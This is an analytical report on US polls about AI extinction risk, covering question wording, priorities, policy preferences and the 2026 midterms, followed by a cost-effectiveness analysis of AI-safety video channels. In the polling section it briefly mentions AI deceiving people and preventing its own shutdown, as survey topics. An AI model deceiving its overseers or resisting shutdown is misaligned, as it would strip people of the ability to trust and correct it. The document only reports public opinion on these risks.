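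Priming, the effect of earlier questions on later answers, made no visible difference to YouGov's 46% in April 2023, and another firm, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question. But YouGov's second questionnaire, which dropped the mention of "profound risks", introduced other possible influences. Respondents had already thought about the end of humanity over several time spans, which could have made them more worried, and they saw AI beside eight other threats, which could have made it seem less alarming. These effects could have cancelled each other out, and to separate them YouGov would have had to assign people at random to different question orders.

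YouGov tested the wording of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development by splitting 1,000 respondents at random into three groups. The first group read a plain question, and 57% supported a pause. The second first read about an open letter from technology leaders that warned of profound risks, and 61% supported a pause. The third also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks, and 60% supported a pause. Each group had only about 330 people, so a difference of up to seven points could be chance, and the test rules out a large effect of wording but not a moderate one.

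The difference between YouGov's two polls was larger. The open-letter version, worded identically in both, won 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, a few days later. In the second poll, people answered it after the questions about AI ending humanity, which one might expect to raise support for a pause. The first poll took place shortly after the letter came out, so the news may have mattered more than question order. The September 2026 polls also followed a week of dramatic warnings, which could have influenced people much as a leading question would.

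Some people tend to say yes whatever the question, which survey researchers call agreement bias. Yes-or-no questions are the most prone to it, but a person in a hurry can also tick "somewhat concerned" all the way down a list. In YouGov's 2023 poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed, including alien invasion. Even if none of those people meant it, they would account for only about ten of the 46 percentage points for concern about AI. This rough estimate misses people who tend to agree with most items but didn't say they were concerned about aliens.

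### People who have not thought about it

Many respondents have probably never considered whether AI could end humanity before a pollster asks them. In August 2025, 34% told YouGov they had little or no understanding of what AI is, and 40% said the same about the issues surrounding it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) tested knowledge directly and found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer could accurately assess its ability to prevent its own shutdown. These two abilities are central to most accounts of how AI might escape control.

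How a poll counts people without an opinion depends on the answers it offers. In April 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents were not sure how concerned they were about AI ending humanity. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on human survival. An online form can show "not sure" as a choice, whereas a telephone interviewer usually records it only when the person says it unprompted. "Somewhat concerned" is a safe answer for people under mild pressure to respond, and those with no view of their own may fall back on what they have heard in the news. In the Politico survey, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it.

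The missing no-opinion option explains only part of the difference between the two polls. Excluding people who gave no opinion raises YouGov's 45% to about 55% and Quinnipiac's 73% to about 74.5%, which narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20. The rise in worry among liberals by September might account for about five more points.

Wording probably explains much of the rest of the gap. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to, because someone can see AI as a threat without expecting it to end the human race. The gap is just as clear in the share who chose the strongest answer, 18% for YouGov and 38% for Quinnipiac, and undecided people affect that comparison much less. YouGov's respondents also seem willing to choose "very concerned", since 63%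 of them gave that answer about deepfakes in April. A pollster could test the effect of wording cheaply by giving each question to a random half of the same sample.

### When AI has to compete with other dangers

Polls report much lower figures for AI when they ask people to choose among causes of extinction. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 4% of Americans named AI as the most likely cause, while YouGov found 46% concerned about it. In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three of the most likely causes, and 16% included "robots / artificial intelligence". The table compares that result with YouGov's 2023 questions, which asked about each cause separately.

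| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chosen among up to three most likely causes, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

When people have to choose among threats, the share worried about nuclear war falls by less than half, while the share for AI falls by about two-thirds and the share for aliens falls almost to zero. The two polls are more than two years apart and differ in more than format, so the exact drops mean little. But the gap between AI and nuclear war is too large for those differences to explain. AI is apparently not among the first dangers that come to mind for most people who are somewhat concerned about it ending humanity.

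Because respondents could choose only three causes, a person might take AI seriously and still leave it out in favor of nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. But the limit can't explain everyone who left AI out. The people who answered chose about 2.3 causes each on average, so at least three in ten adults named fewer than three. Even if everyone who picked AI was in that group, at least 15% of adults left AI out when they could have added it. Political differences over other dangers also affect the result, since 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans chose climate change, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI.

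The rise from 4% to 16% isn't evidence of growing fear, because Rethink Priorities counted only each person's first choice, while YouGov counted up to three. The second figure would have been higher even if nobody had changed their mind. YouGov labels its version a tracking question, and asking it again would show whether the events of 2026 moved AI up from fifth place, where it ranked in 2025, behind asteroids.

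ABC's October poll included other AI risks besides extinction, which came last of the five in the article. Adults most often saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), greater economic inequality (54%) and extinction (33%). The 40-point gap between first and last shows that people weren't simply calling every AI risk high, though a third of adults is still a large share to see a high risk of everyone dying.

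### What people picture

Most of those who are worried may be more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults in September which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. If the 73% who were concerned about human survival split in the same way, only about a quarter of all adults would worry mainly about AI acting on its own. This is a rough guess, because harming humanity covers much more than ending it, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to choose autonomous AI.

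The CBS News poll two weeks earlier asked about the two dangers separately and found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. So Quinnipiac's 33% is the share who put rogue AI first when they could pick only one danger, not the share who take it seriously.

Another pair of Quinnipiac results suggests that some people have nothing very specific in mind. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 38% were very concerned. Six months later, the same share were very concerned about human survival. Some respondents may express the same general unease whichever AI danger the interviewer mentions. Worry about survival may also have been much lower in March and happened to reach 38% by September. Quinnipiac interviewed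 different people each time, so we can't tell from the matching figures which explanation is right.

This uncertainty matters to anyone who cites the polls to support a particular policy. Someone who fears that terrorists will use chatbots may want strict limits on who can use AI but care little about whether companies can control a superintelligent system.

### Polls commissioned by campaigners

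Organisations that want tighter rules on AI pay for many of the polls about it. They have an obvious interest in high numbers, but the highest number in this group of polls comes from a university. A poll's questions and published methods are a better guide to its reliability than who paid for it.

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published its questions in full in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). One question asked whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Among adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

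The total happens to match Politico's 63%, but it concerns a much weaker claim. "Could be used" requires only a possibility, the examples prompt people to think of frightening uses, and the yes-or-no format encourages agreement. A person who fears blackmail but thinks AI-made weapons are science fiction would also say yes. The result is reasonable evidence that most Americans think AI can be dangerous, but almost no evidence about their views on extinction. Demand Progress published the wording, so readers can check this.

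The Future of Life Institute reports that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who is sure that companies will build good safeguards could still agree, so the figure doesn't measure how many people expect the harm. In the same survey, majorities considered the risks of very advanced AI a good reason not to develop it and its benefits a good reason to do so. Quoting only one of these results, even accurately, could leave a false impression.

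Campaigners' polls can be quite open about method. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed likely voters in eight states for *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). The report lists the survey dates, the use of web panels and the traits used for weighting, and links to full results. The institute also weighted respondents by whether they passed attention checks. The stated margin of error for 3,969 people is 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of that size, so it seems to allow for the uncertainty that weighting adds.

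By contrast, the margins of error for the Politico poll (±2.2) and the Demand Progress poll (±2.19) match the simple formula, which makes no such allowance. The Argument, which is not a campaign group, provides its full tables only to paying subscribers. The institute's respondents are still not a random sample of voters, and opinion in eight politically contested states may differ from opinion in the country as a whole.

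Disclosure has a limit too, because a campaign group chooses which questions to commission and which answers to put in its press release. Anyone can check a published question for loaded wording, but they can't tell from the published methods whether the group left out another question because the answers didn't support its case.

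## How much the worry counts: priorities, policies and votes

In most of the polls so far, pollsters asked people directly whether AI worries them. Campaigners who hope that a worried public will act also need to know how AI compares with people's other worries. The share who treat AI as a priority depends heavily on the form of the question, and ranges from almost nobody to nearly half of registered voters.

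### Ranking AI against other issues

Few US adults seem to name AI when asked an open question, which is the hardest test of how much the worry counts. Every month, Gallup telephones a random sample of adults and asks them to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers. In July 2026, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got less than half a percent in every month from January to July except April, when it got 1%. A few more people may have had AI in mind when they named unemployment, but only 1% of adults named that in July. July's interviews ended on the 19th, before the public knew of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach.

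Few people name other long-term dangers in answer to this question either. In July, only 1% of adults named the environment, pollution or climate change, although climate change has had decades of publicity.

A closed list reminds people that an issue exists. For Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16, which the pollster shuffled for each person so that no issue gained from being near the top. Jain reports a similar measure from The Argument's June poll, in which 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the spring of 2026 but had risen in importance more than any other.

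Pollsters get far higher figures when people rate each issue separately, because people can then call any number of issues important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said that AI was very important to their vote in that autumn's congressional elections. AI came 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%) but slightly ahead of environment and climate policy (41%), another issue that almost nobody names unprompted. AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

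A person could give any of these answers and still go weeks without thinking about AI. The closest evidence on worry in daily life comes from Quinnipiac, which asked whether people worry about their own job becoming obsolete. Pollsters could ask a comparable question about extinction, such as how often someone had thought about it in the past week.

### Expecting extinction and ranking AI low

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That is about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. About 2% of voters, or roughly 60 people, thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two.

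In the same figures, the two answers are only weakly connected. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of the other voters (4 out of 73). If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of voters (27% of 6%) would give both. The actual figure is about 2%, and rounding alone could explain the difference. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who rank AI highly do not expect extinction, so they must have some other reason for ranking it highly.

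Jain's title goes too far in describing these voters as people who "don't care". A voter who could pick only two issues may have put AI third, after her rent and health insurance. Still, it is odd that expecting everyone to die makes so little difference to how they rank AI.

Many people may not really believe the answer they gave. Someone who dislikes AI may express that by saying extinction is likely, then rank issues by what she actually worries about. Politico's September poll also gives some reason to doubt that people believe such answers. In that poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause its development, so at least 15% of adults saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause wouldn't work, or had a very small number in mind when they chose "moderate".

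Distance in time may explain less than one would think. In a survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 for the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. They could still expect any catastrophe to come much later, since few people in YouGov's 2023 poll thought humanity was likely to end within ten years.

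Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs have a related explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain's article reports that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain also cites *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States until 2022. He says that ending it was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison fits extinction poorly, because no voters would be left to react. A smaller disaster might change votes, and Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

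Helplessness is harder to measure. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brings up the Terminator films and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many others seem to expect to have no say. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about half thought that companies would develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", while only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. But feeling powerless doesn't usually stop people from naming a problem. The government itself tops Gallup's list of problems, though few of the people who name it can expect to fix it.

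The best-supported explanation is that people are worried about everyday costs. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults, 74% were very concerned about the price of gasoline and energy, 73% about food and consumer goods, and 66% about housing, compared with half who were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. The energy figure had been 43% in January, before the United States went to war with Iran, so concern about a problem can grow quickly once it affects what people pay each week.

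Living costs can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also concern voters who expect no AI catastrophe. Voters who do expect one should still rank AI highly more often than the rest, but in The Argument's poll they were barely more likely to do so. Most likely, living costs fill the top places on people's lists, and people hold their views on extinction too loosely to have much reason to move AI up.

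Some concern about AI may also be counted under another issue. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system they believe is already rigged for the elite. A voter who thinks this way may choose "the economy" from a list of issues and partly mean AI.

### What people want done

People who consider AI a low priority can still have views on what should happen to it. Most want AI companies to go more slowly or follow stricter rules. The share who want them to stop depends largely on whether the poll also offers slowing down as an option.

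| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026, from The Blaze | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026, from The Straits Times | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
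| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026, from Los Angeles Times | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who think companies should never develop superhuman AI and people who would wait until it is proven safe. That may partly explain why it is higher than the 30% who chose a stop in Quinnipiac's poll. Many of the Quinnipiac respondents who chose a slowdown would probably have chosen a stop if the only alternative had been to carry on. CBS News similarly concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

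The two surveys also asked about different things. The Future of Life Institute gave people a short description of superhuman AI, which does not exist yet, before asking whether companies should build it. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", and some respondents may have thought of the systems they already use, which are harder to give up than hypothetical ones.

Politico's question did not offer slowing down as an option, and it attached a reason to each of the two options it did offer. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, an article on a Romanian news site, the first was that AI is good enough at present, so developers should pause to reduce risks. The second was that they should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Neither option fits well for someone who finds today's AI disappointing but wants a pause for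 safety.

This may have contributed to the 22% of Americans who said they didn't know. The pollster sorted people into right and left by their 2024 vote, and only 16% of those on the right and 13% of those on the left didn't know. People outside those two groups must therefore have been undecided far more often, and many of them had probably not voted. Support for a pause was similar in the other countries surveyed, ranging from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

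Fewer people want a permanent ban. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 17% thought that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, while another 40% wanted to halt its development until it was proven safe and controllable. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence. Support for such a ban among the 64% who want no superhuman AI, at least for now, might well depend on whether it included a way to lift it.

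Safety rules are more popular than any particular pace of AI development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Slower development is hardly a drawback for the 77% who want companies to slow down or stop, so the 86% doesn't measure how much people would give up for safety. A better question would have people weigh safety against something they want, such as cheaper medicines or a higher income.

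### When other countries enter the question

President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Pollsters have asked about this trade-off in several ways, and most people still choose caution.

When Reuters and Ipsos asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose making sure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the same poll, 13% called a slowdown a bad thing, so mentioning the race does seem to bring out more opposition. But about a third had no opinion on the slowdown, while nearly everyone answered the trade-off question, so some of the ten-point difference may come from people who had no strong view but had to pick a side.

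In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half said the same about competing with China. Some people said both, but because they rated each goal separately, the poll doesn't show which one they would drop if they could not have both.

Politico came closer to asking what people would give up for safety. Digi24 reports that majorities in several of the six countries found it acceptable for their own country to fall behind in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. Trump's voters were more reluctant. According to Irtafax, 44% of them favoured a pause in development and 40% wanted to continue, but nearly half said that the United States must not fall behind other countries, even at some risk. So at least a few of those who did not choose to continue were still willing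 to accept some risk to avoid falling behind.

"Safely and responsibly" is an easy phrase to choose, and people may choose it because they assume America will stay ahead anyway. Pollsters could ask a harder question by telling respondents that China will build superintelligence first if American companies stop. They could also describe an agreement under which both countries stop. Support for a pause might be much lower in the first case and higher in the second.

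### Trust in companies and parties

Few Americans would leave these decisions to the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had little, and only 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

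The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies very close behind. When it asked whose guidance on AI safety people would trust most, 69% gave answers that included AI researchers at universities and non-profits or international bodies. Companies and their leaders scored much lower.

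Trust in government agencies doesn't extend to the politicians who would direct them. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but the Democrats gained little. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

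Either party could presumably win over some of these voters. For now, someone who wants stricter rules on AI but trusts neither party has no obvious way to vote for such rules, which may be one reason AI stays low on lists of voting issues.

### The 2026 midterms

Shortly before the election, Quinnipiac found that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI (WSHU, *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, described the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and a somewhat slower pace and one who is "more go, go, go". Real candidates also have a party, a record and positions on other issues, so the share of voters who would decide on this basis was probably much smaller.

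CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres, the large computing sites that run the technology, were a major factor for over half of voters in the US elections of 3 November 2026. Few people named the issue on Gallup's open question, but here voters could name as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

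These figures come from the Voter Poll, for which the research firm SSRS interviews people at polling places and in the weeks before the election. ABC, CNN, CBS, NBC, Fox News and the Associated Press all planned to use it, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) carries the Associated Press's account, which found that the economy or democracy was the top issue for most of about 80,000 voters. This doesn't independently confirm CBS's report, because both used the same survey. CBS also warned that its results would change as officials counted more votes.

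It is hard to tell whether data centres decided any races. Some winners had made them central to their campaigns, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in the Texas governor's race. Both are Democrats, and Democrats had other advantages. In the early exit polls, Trump's approval was 38%, and about three-quarters of voters were at least dissatisfied with the country's direction. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted mainly for Republican candidates.

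### Data centres, jobs and extinction as separate motives

CBS's figure for voters who told exit pollsters that AI data centres were a major factor doesn't separate them by reason. Some may have been angry about noise or their electricity bills, while others may have feared for their jobs or believed that the machines inside would one day kill their children. The figure could even include voters who wanted a data centre for the tax revenue, since a factor can count in favour of a candidate as well as against.

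Local nuisance probably accounts for much of the opposition to data centres. Malloy attributes the opposition in Quinnipiac's poll mainly to concern about the environment, along with noise and energy use. In earlier CBS polling, people's doubts also came from concerns about the environment and resources, although more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. In Pew's October results, 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 44% called AI very important to their vote. So at least 17% of voters disliked such leaders without considering AI very important to their vote.

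Opinion also splits more along political lines on data centres than on extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their community, a gap of 30 points. In Politico's poll, the gap between left and right on extinction was 11 points. If the same hostility to AI produced both answers, the two gaps would probably be more similar.

Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, made much the same point about Politico's poll, calling the two "distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing", but it saw little difference between the parties on data centres. The size of that difference may depend on the question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about 60% supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party. Opposing a nearby data centre is a stronger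 position than supporting limits in general, and Democrats seem more willing to take it.

The two kinds of opposition partly overlap. CBS's exit poll found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. A fight over a local data centre could turn people against AI, or people who already dislike AI could be quicker to object to data centres. It isn't clear from the poll which explanation is right. Thinking that AI does more harm than good is also a much broader complaint than fearing extinction.

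Concern about jobs is a third motive, and perhaps the strongest for many people. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Blue Rose Research found that 79% worried that the government has no plan for managing the displacement of entire industries. Theusch, who talked about the Terminator films, also told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, so a poll about either extinction or work could count him as worried.

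The Future of Life Institute found a different order when it asked people to rate reasons against developing advanced AI. The reasons with the most support concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. But these respondents had just read a description of superhuman AI, and superhuman AI makes extinction easier to imagine than a chatbot does. In ABC's October poll, which asked about the risks of AI more generally, far more people saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction.

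The Voter Poll could separate these motives at the next election by randomly dividing its sample into three groups. One group would say how much data centres mattered to their vote, another how much AI and jobs did, and the third how much the risk of losing control of AI did. For now, a campaigner who cites the midterms as a vote against superintelligence may be counting many people who objected only to noise from data centres.

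## What AI-safety channels reach, and how it is counted

Channels devoted to AI risk reach a small part of the public. One of the most successful is AI in Context, which 80,000 Hours started on YouTube in 2025. Its first video had passed 10 million views by the time its third came out. Even if every view had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached only about 4% of American adults.

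### The main channels

Robert Miles has made explainer videos about AI safety for about ten years, with little competition for most of that time. In September 2025 he put the total watch time on his own channel at 46 million minutes, and he estimated that his videos on Computerphile, a computer science channel, had added another 97 million. By these figures, Computerphile accounts for about two-thirds of the time people have spent watching his videos. He gave the figures in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a forum post by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen about what AI-safety videos cost.

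Rational Animations turns essays and research papers into animated stories that average about 12 minutes. It describes itself as a remote team of about 40 artists, writers and "tech dorks" (vidIQ, *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*, 2025). It had 351,000 subscribers in April 2025. By 17 August 2026 it had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million total views, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*.

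Many of those views have little to do with AI. The channel's most-viewed video, with 5.5 million views, shows Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. OutlierKit, which sells YouTube statistics, classified 16 of 48 recent videos as AI safety. The rest covered subjects such as effective altruism, philosophy and aliens.

AI in Context makes documentaries with film lighting and sets, and its presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor. Messinger and Floyd wrote in the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, that they wanted to inform, entertain and energise people. The first video retells AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. The second, which has passed 3 million views, is about the day Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, called itself MechaHitler. The two videos had brought in nearly 250,000 subscribers by December 2025, about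 twice as many as Rational Animations gained in the 16 months to August 2026.

Drew Spartz runs Species, a channel that focuses on worst-case scenarios such as an AI takeover. Its videos average 18 minutes, with a new one every 28 days, according to Social Discovery's statistics page *Species*, whose latest listed video dates from May 2026. *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success* reports that one Species video reached 8 million views in three weeks.

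Long interview podcasts have much smaller audiences. The 80,000 Hours Podcast had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple after eight years (80,000 Hours, *Changes to the 80k podcast*). The organisation also posts the interviews on its main YouTube channel, where videos average 22,000 views (OutlierKit, *80,000 Hours YouTube channel analysis*). Its podcast team had seven staff in early 2026 (80,000 Hours, *Half-year update*, 2026). Other podcasts in the field include Cognitive Revolution, Doom Debates and one from the Future of Life Institute.

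Adding these audiences together could count the same people more than once. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts, documentaries and TikTok clips about AI, says that people who watch AI-safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels (Trazzi, 2025, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*). If he is right, five channels with 200,000 subscribers each may have far fewer than a million distinct subscribers between them. The big platforms also define a view differently, and YouTube recently changed its own definition for some videos, according to *The L@B Report*, a newsletter from the consultancy Global Strategy Group.

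### Putting a price on a minute

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to do for AI-safety videos what GiveWell does for charities, which is to estimate how much good each dollar does and publish the working. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that has backed several AI-safety video projects, and Abramovitch helps to choose what it funds. The version in their newsletter, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, gives a formula for quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. Divided by cost, it becomes:

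$$\text{adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar} = \frac{V \times L \times w \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m}{C}$$

Here *V* is the number of views, *L* the length of the video in minutes, *w* the average share of it that people watch, and *C* the cost. The three *Q* terms are scores that the evaluator chooses:

- *Qa* is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10. As an extreme case, Abramovitch suggests a billion for an audience consisting only of the President of the United States.
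- *Qf* is the fidelity of the message, meaning how much gets across and how important it is. An average Robert Miles video scores 1. If you would swap four minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores a quarter.
- *Qm* is the alignment of the message with what the evaluator most wants people to hear, from 1 down to −1. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call for a pause half as much, would give the call for a pause 0.5.

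Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on each channel. He assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, a figure he took from conversations with creators. He also asked the creators for their own data and used it when they provided it.

Costs included a market-rate salary for anyone who worked unpaid, because that person could have earned money elsewhere. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs. For Cognitive Revolution, he subtracted $500,000 of revenue from $750,000 of costs, which left $250,000 and tripled its minutes per dollar.

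Species and Cognitive Revolution ranked highest, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing through either YouTube or Super Bowl advertising.

That comparison overstates the channels' advantage because it sets adjusted minutes against unadjusted ones. Raw figures for AI in Context allow a fairer comparison. People had watched its first video for 1.4 million hours by December 2025, and the team estimated that it cost about $160,000, including staff time. That is about 525 minutes per dollar, still more than 60 times what YouTube advertising would buy. But the video is one of the field's biggest hits, and a typical one would do much worse.

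### Why the biggest spender placed low

Rational Animations had the most views on the list but ranked eighth in value for money. It had spent $4.4 million, which Abramovitch said was more than all the other creators combined. It also ranked eighth before he applied any quality scores, so its audience score does not explain its rank.

Michael Dickens, a commenter on *Early work*, reworked the data to show views per dollar. The table lists his figures beside the audience scores mentioned in the discussion.

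| Channel | Views per dollar | Audience score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 2 |
| AI in Context | 36 | – |
| Species | 35 | – |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 6 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 12 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 4 |

Rational Animations did badly here too, but the comparison with AI in Context is a little unfair because Rational Animations' costs cover years of work, including videos that few people watched. AI in Context had made only one full video, whose cost Abramovitch put at $126,000. Chana Messinger, who runs AI in Context's video team, warned in the same discussion that its next videos would probably do less well. Its second video cost slightly more than the first and had 30% as many views by December 2025.

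The ranking also uses average costs, as Abramovitch acknowledged, but a donor needs to know what the next $100,000 would achieve. For an established animation studio, that could be more or less than the average, and it can't be estimated from the spreadsheet.

### One film, worked through

Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* is a 27-minute film about superintelligence, which won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. A commenter used the film to show how the formula works. It had 507,000 views, so if the average viewer watched a third of it:

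$$507{,}000 \times 27 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 4{,}563{,}000 \text{ viewer-minutes}$$

$$\frac{4{,}563{,}000}{\$20{,}000} \approx 228 \text{ viewer-minutes per dollar}$$

The view count and video length come from YouTube. The share watched is a guess, and the commenter did not know the cost, so used the prize amount instead. Trazzi believes that Shepherd spent less than $20,000 in cash, but that her time would add to the cost. If the full cost were $60,000, the result would fall to 76.

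The assumption that viewers watch 33% of a video could also be far from the truth. Trazzi says that viewers watch about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. With those shares, the estimate for *Writing Doom* would be 274 or 82 minutes per dollar. They also suggest that the 33% assumption made podcasts look nearly three times as good as they should, at least where Abramovitch had no data from the creator.

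Several creators found larger errors in their own entries. Trazzi said the viewer-minutes for his TikTok clips were too low by a factor of ten. He also pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's podcast had only about 1 million of the 17 million views credited to it. The rest belonged to other videos on the institute's YouTube channel, including popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Counting only the podcast's own views would lower its figure from 35 views per dollar to about 2.

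Miles objected to Abramovitch's assumptions of $1 million in costs and 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He thought he had received about $300,000 in grants, though he hadn't kept careful track, and he wanted to include his Computerphile videos. With both changes, his viewer-minutes per dollar would be 12 to 15 times higher. Someone replied in defense of the $1 million that the estimate included the income Miles gave up in the years when he paid for his own work.

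Abramovitch welcomed corrections but stood by most of his method, and said nearly every creator wanted rules that would improve their own numbers. Chen said the two of them had very little time for the project and preferred to publish early and let people correct the data in public. Publishing early is a reasonable way to start a spreadsheet, but several entries were wrong by a factor of ten, and a donor can't rely on small differences between channels.

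### The audience score

If the fidelity and alignment scores for *Writing Doom* are both 1, the film produces about 456 adjusted minutes per dollar with an audience score of 2, the score Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok viewers. Changing only the audience score to 12, the score for Miles's viewers, raises the result to about 2,740.

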